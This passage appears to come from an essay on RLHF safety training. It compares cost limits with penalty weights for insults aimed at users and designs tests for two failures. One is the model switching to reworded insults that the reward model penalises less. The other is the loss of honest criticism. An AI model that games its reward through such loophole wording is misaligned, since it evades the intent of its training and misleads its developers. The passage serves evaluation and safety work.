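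A limit such as "no more than five attacks on users per 10,000 replies" is a clear rule, which makes it easier to explain than a weight. A weight such as "attacks on users count three times as much" needs evidence that nobody has. Separate limits for users and groups also prevent trade-offs between the two. Choosing limits is still a value judgment, as choosing weights is.

Limits have their own problems. Once a model meets the limit, training puts little pressure on it to reduce attacks further. Rare attacks also make the multiplier hard to adjust. At five attacks per 10,000 replies, a batch of 500 would usually contain none, so the multiplier would tend to fall until an attack appeared. *Safe RLHF-V* uses a moving average of the cost, which would reduce these swings but also delay the response to a real increase. Both approaches depend on the cost model or judge, and a limit doesn't cover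 attacks that the cost model or judge misses.

For unprompted slurs against users, a strict limit seems better to me than a weight, because hardly any helpful reply requires such a slur. Useful criticism can hurt, so for feedback, a moderate penalty with a check for blandness makes more sense.

### Testing for both failures

A developer could test for rewording and lost criticism by training two copies of the same language model, one with a target weight of 1 and one with a weight of 3. Both copies would answer the same new prompts. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating this kind of test with at least two different starting models.

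The first test would check for rewording. Its prompts should include situations that tend to produce insults, such as role-play, abusive users and requests for blunt advice. Without knowing which copy wrote a reply, human raters would mark whether it demeans anyone, then record the target and the wording. They should count sarcasm and phrases like "people like you" as well as direct insults.

Before training the language model, the developer can also test the reward model on matched sentences, such as "You are lazy" and "People like you are lazy". If the second sentence gets a much smaller penalty, the language model could learn to use that wording as a loophole. Equal penalties wouldn't prove that the reward is safe, because the language model might find another wording that gets a smaller penalty.

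The second test would use pairs of essays that are identical except for one planted mistake, with the same user request for both. Raters would check whether each copy of the model points out the mistake and gives the flawed essay a lower mark. Gentler wording is fine if the criticism is still there. A developer would need about 300 flawed essays for each copy to detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of mistakes that the model points out.

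The results of the two tests need to be read together:

| Direct attacks | Reworded attacks | Mistakes pointed out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall or stay rare | About the same | The weight works as intended |
| Fall | Rise | About the same | The model has changed its wording |
| Fall | Fall or stay rare | Fall | The weight suppresses criticism |
| Fall | Rise | Fall | Both failures have occurred |

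Testing a few weights between 1 and 3 would also show roughly the weight at which criticism starts to disappear. In the feedback example, that happens at 2, but the real figure would depend on the judge, the starting model and the kind of work users submit.
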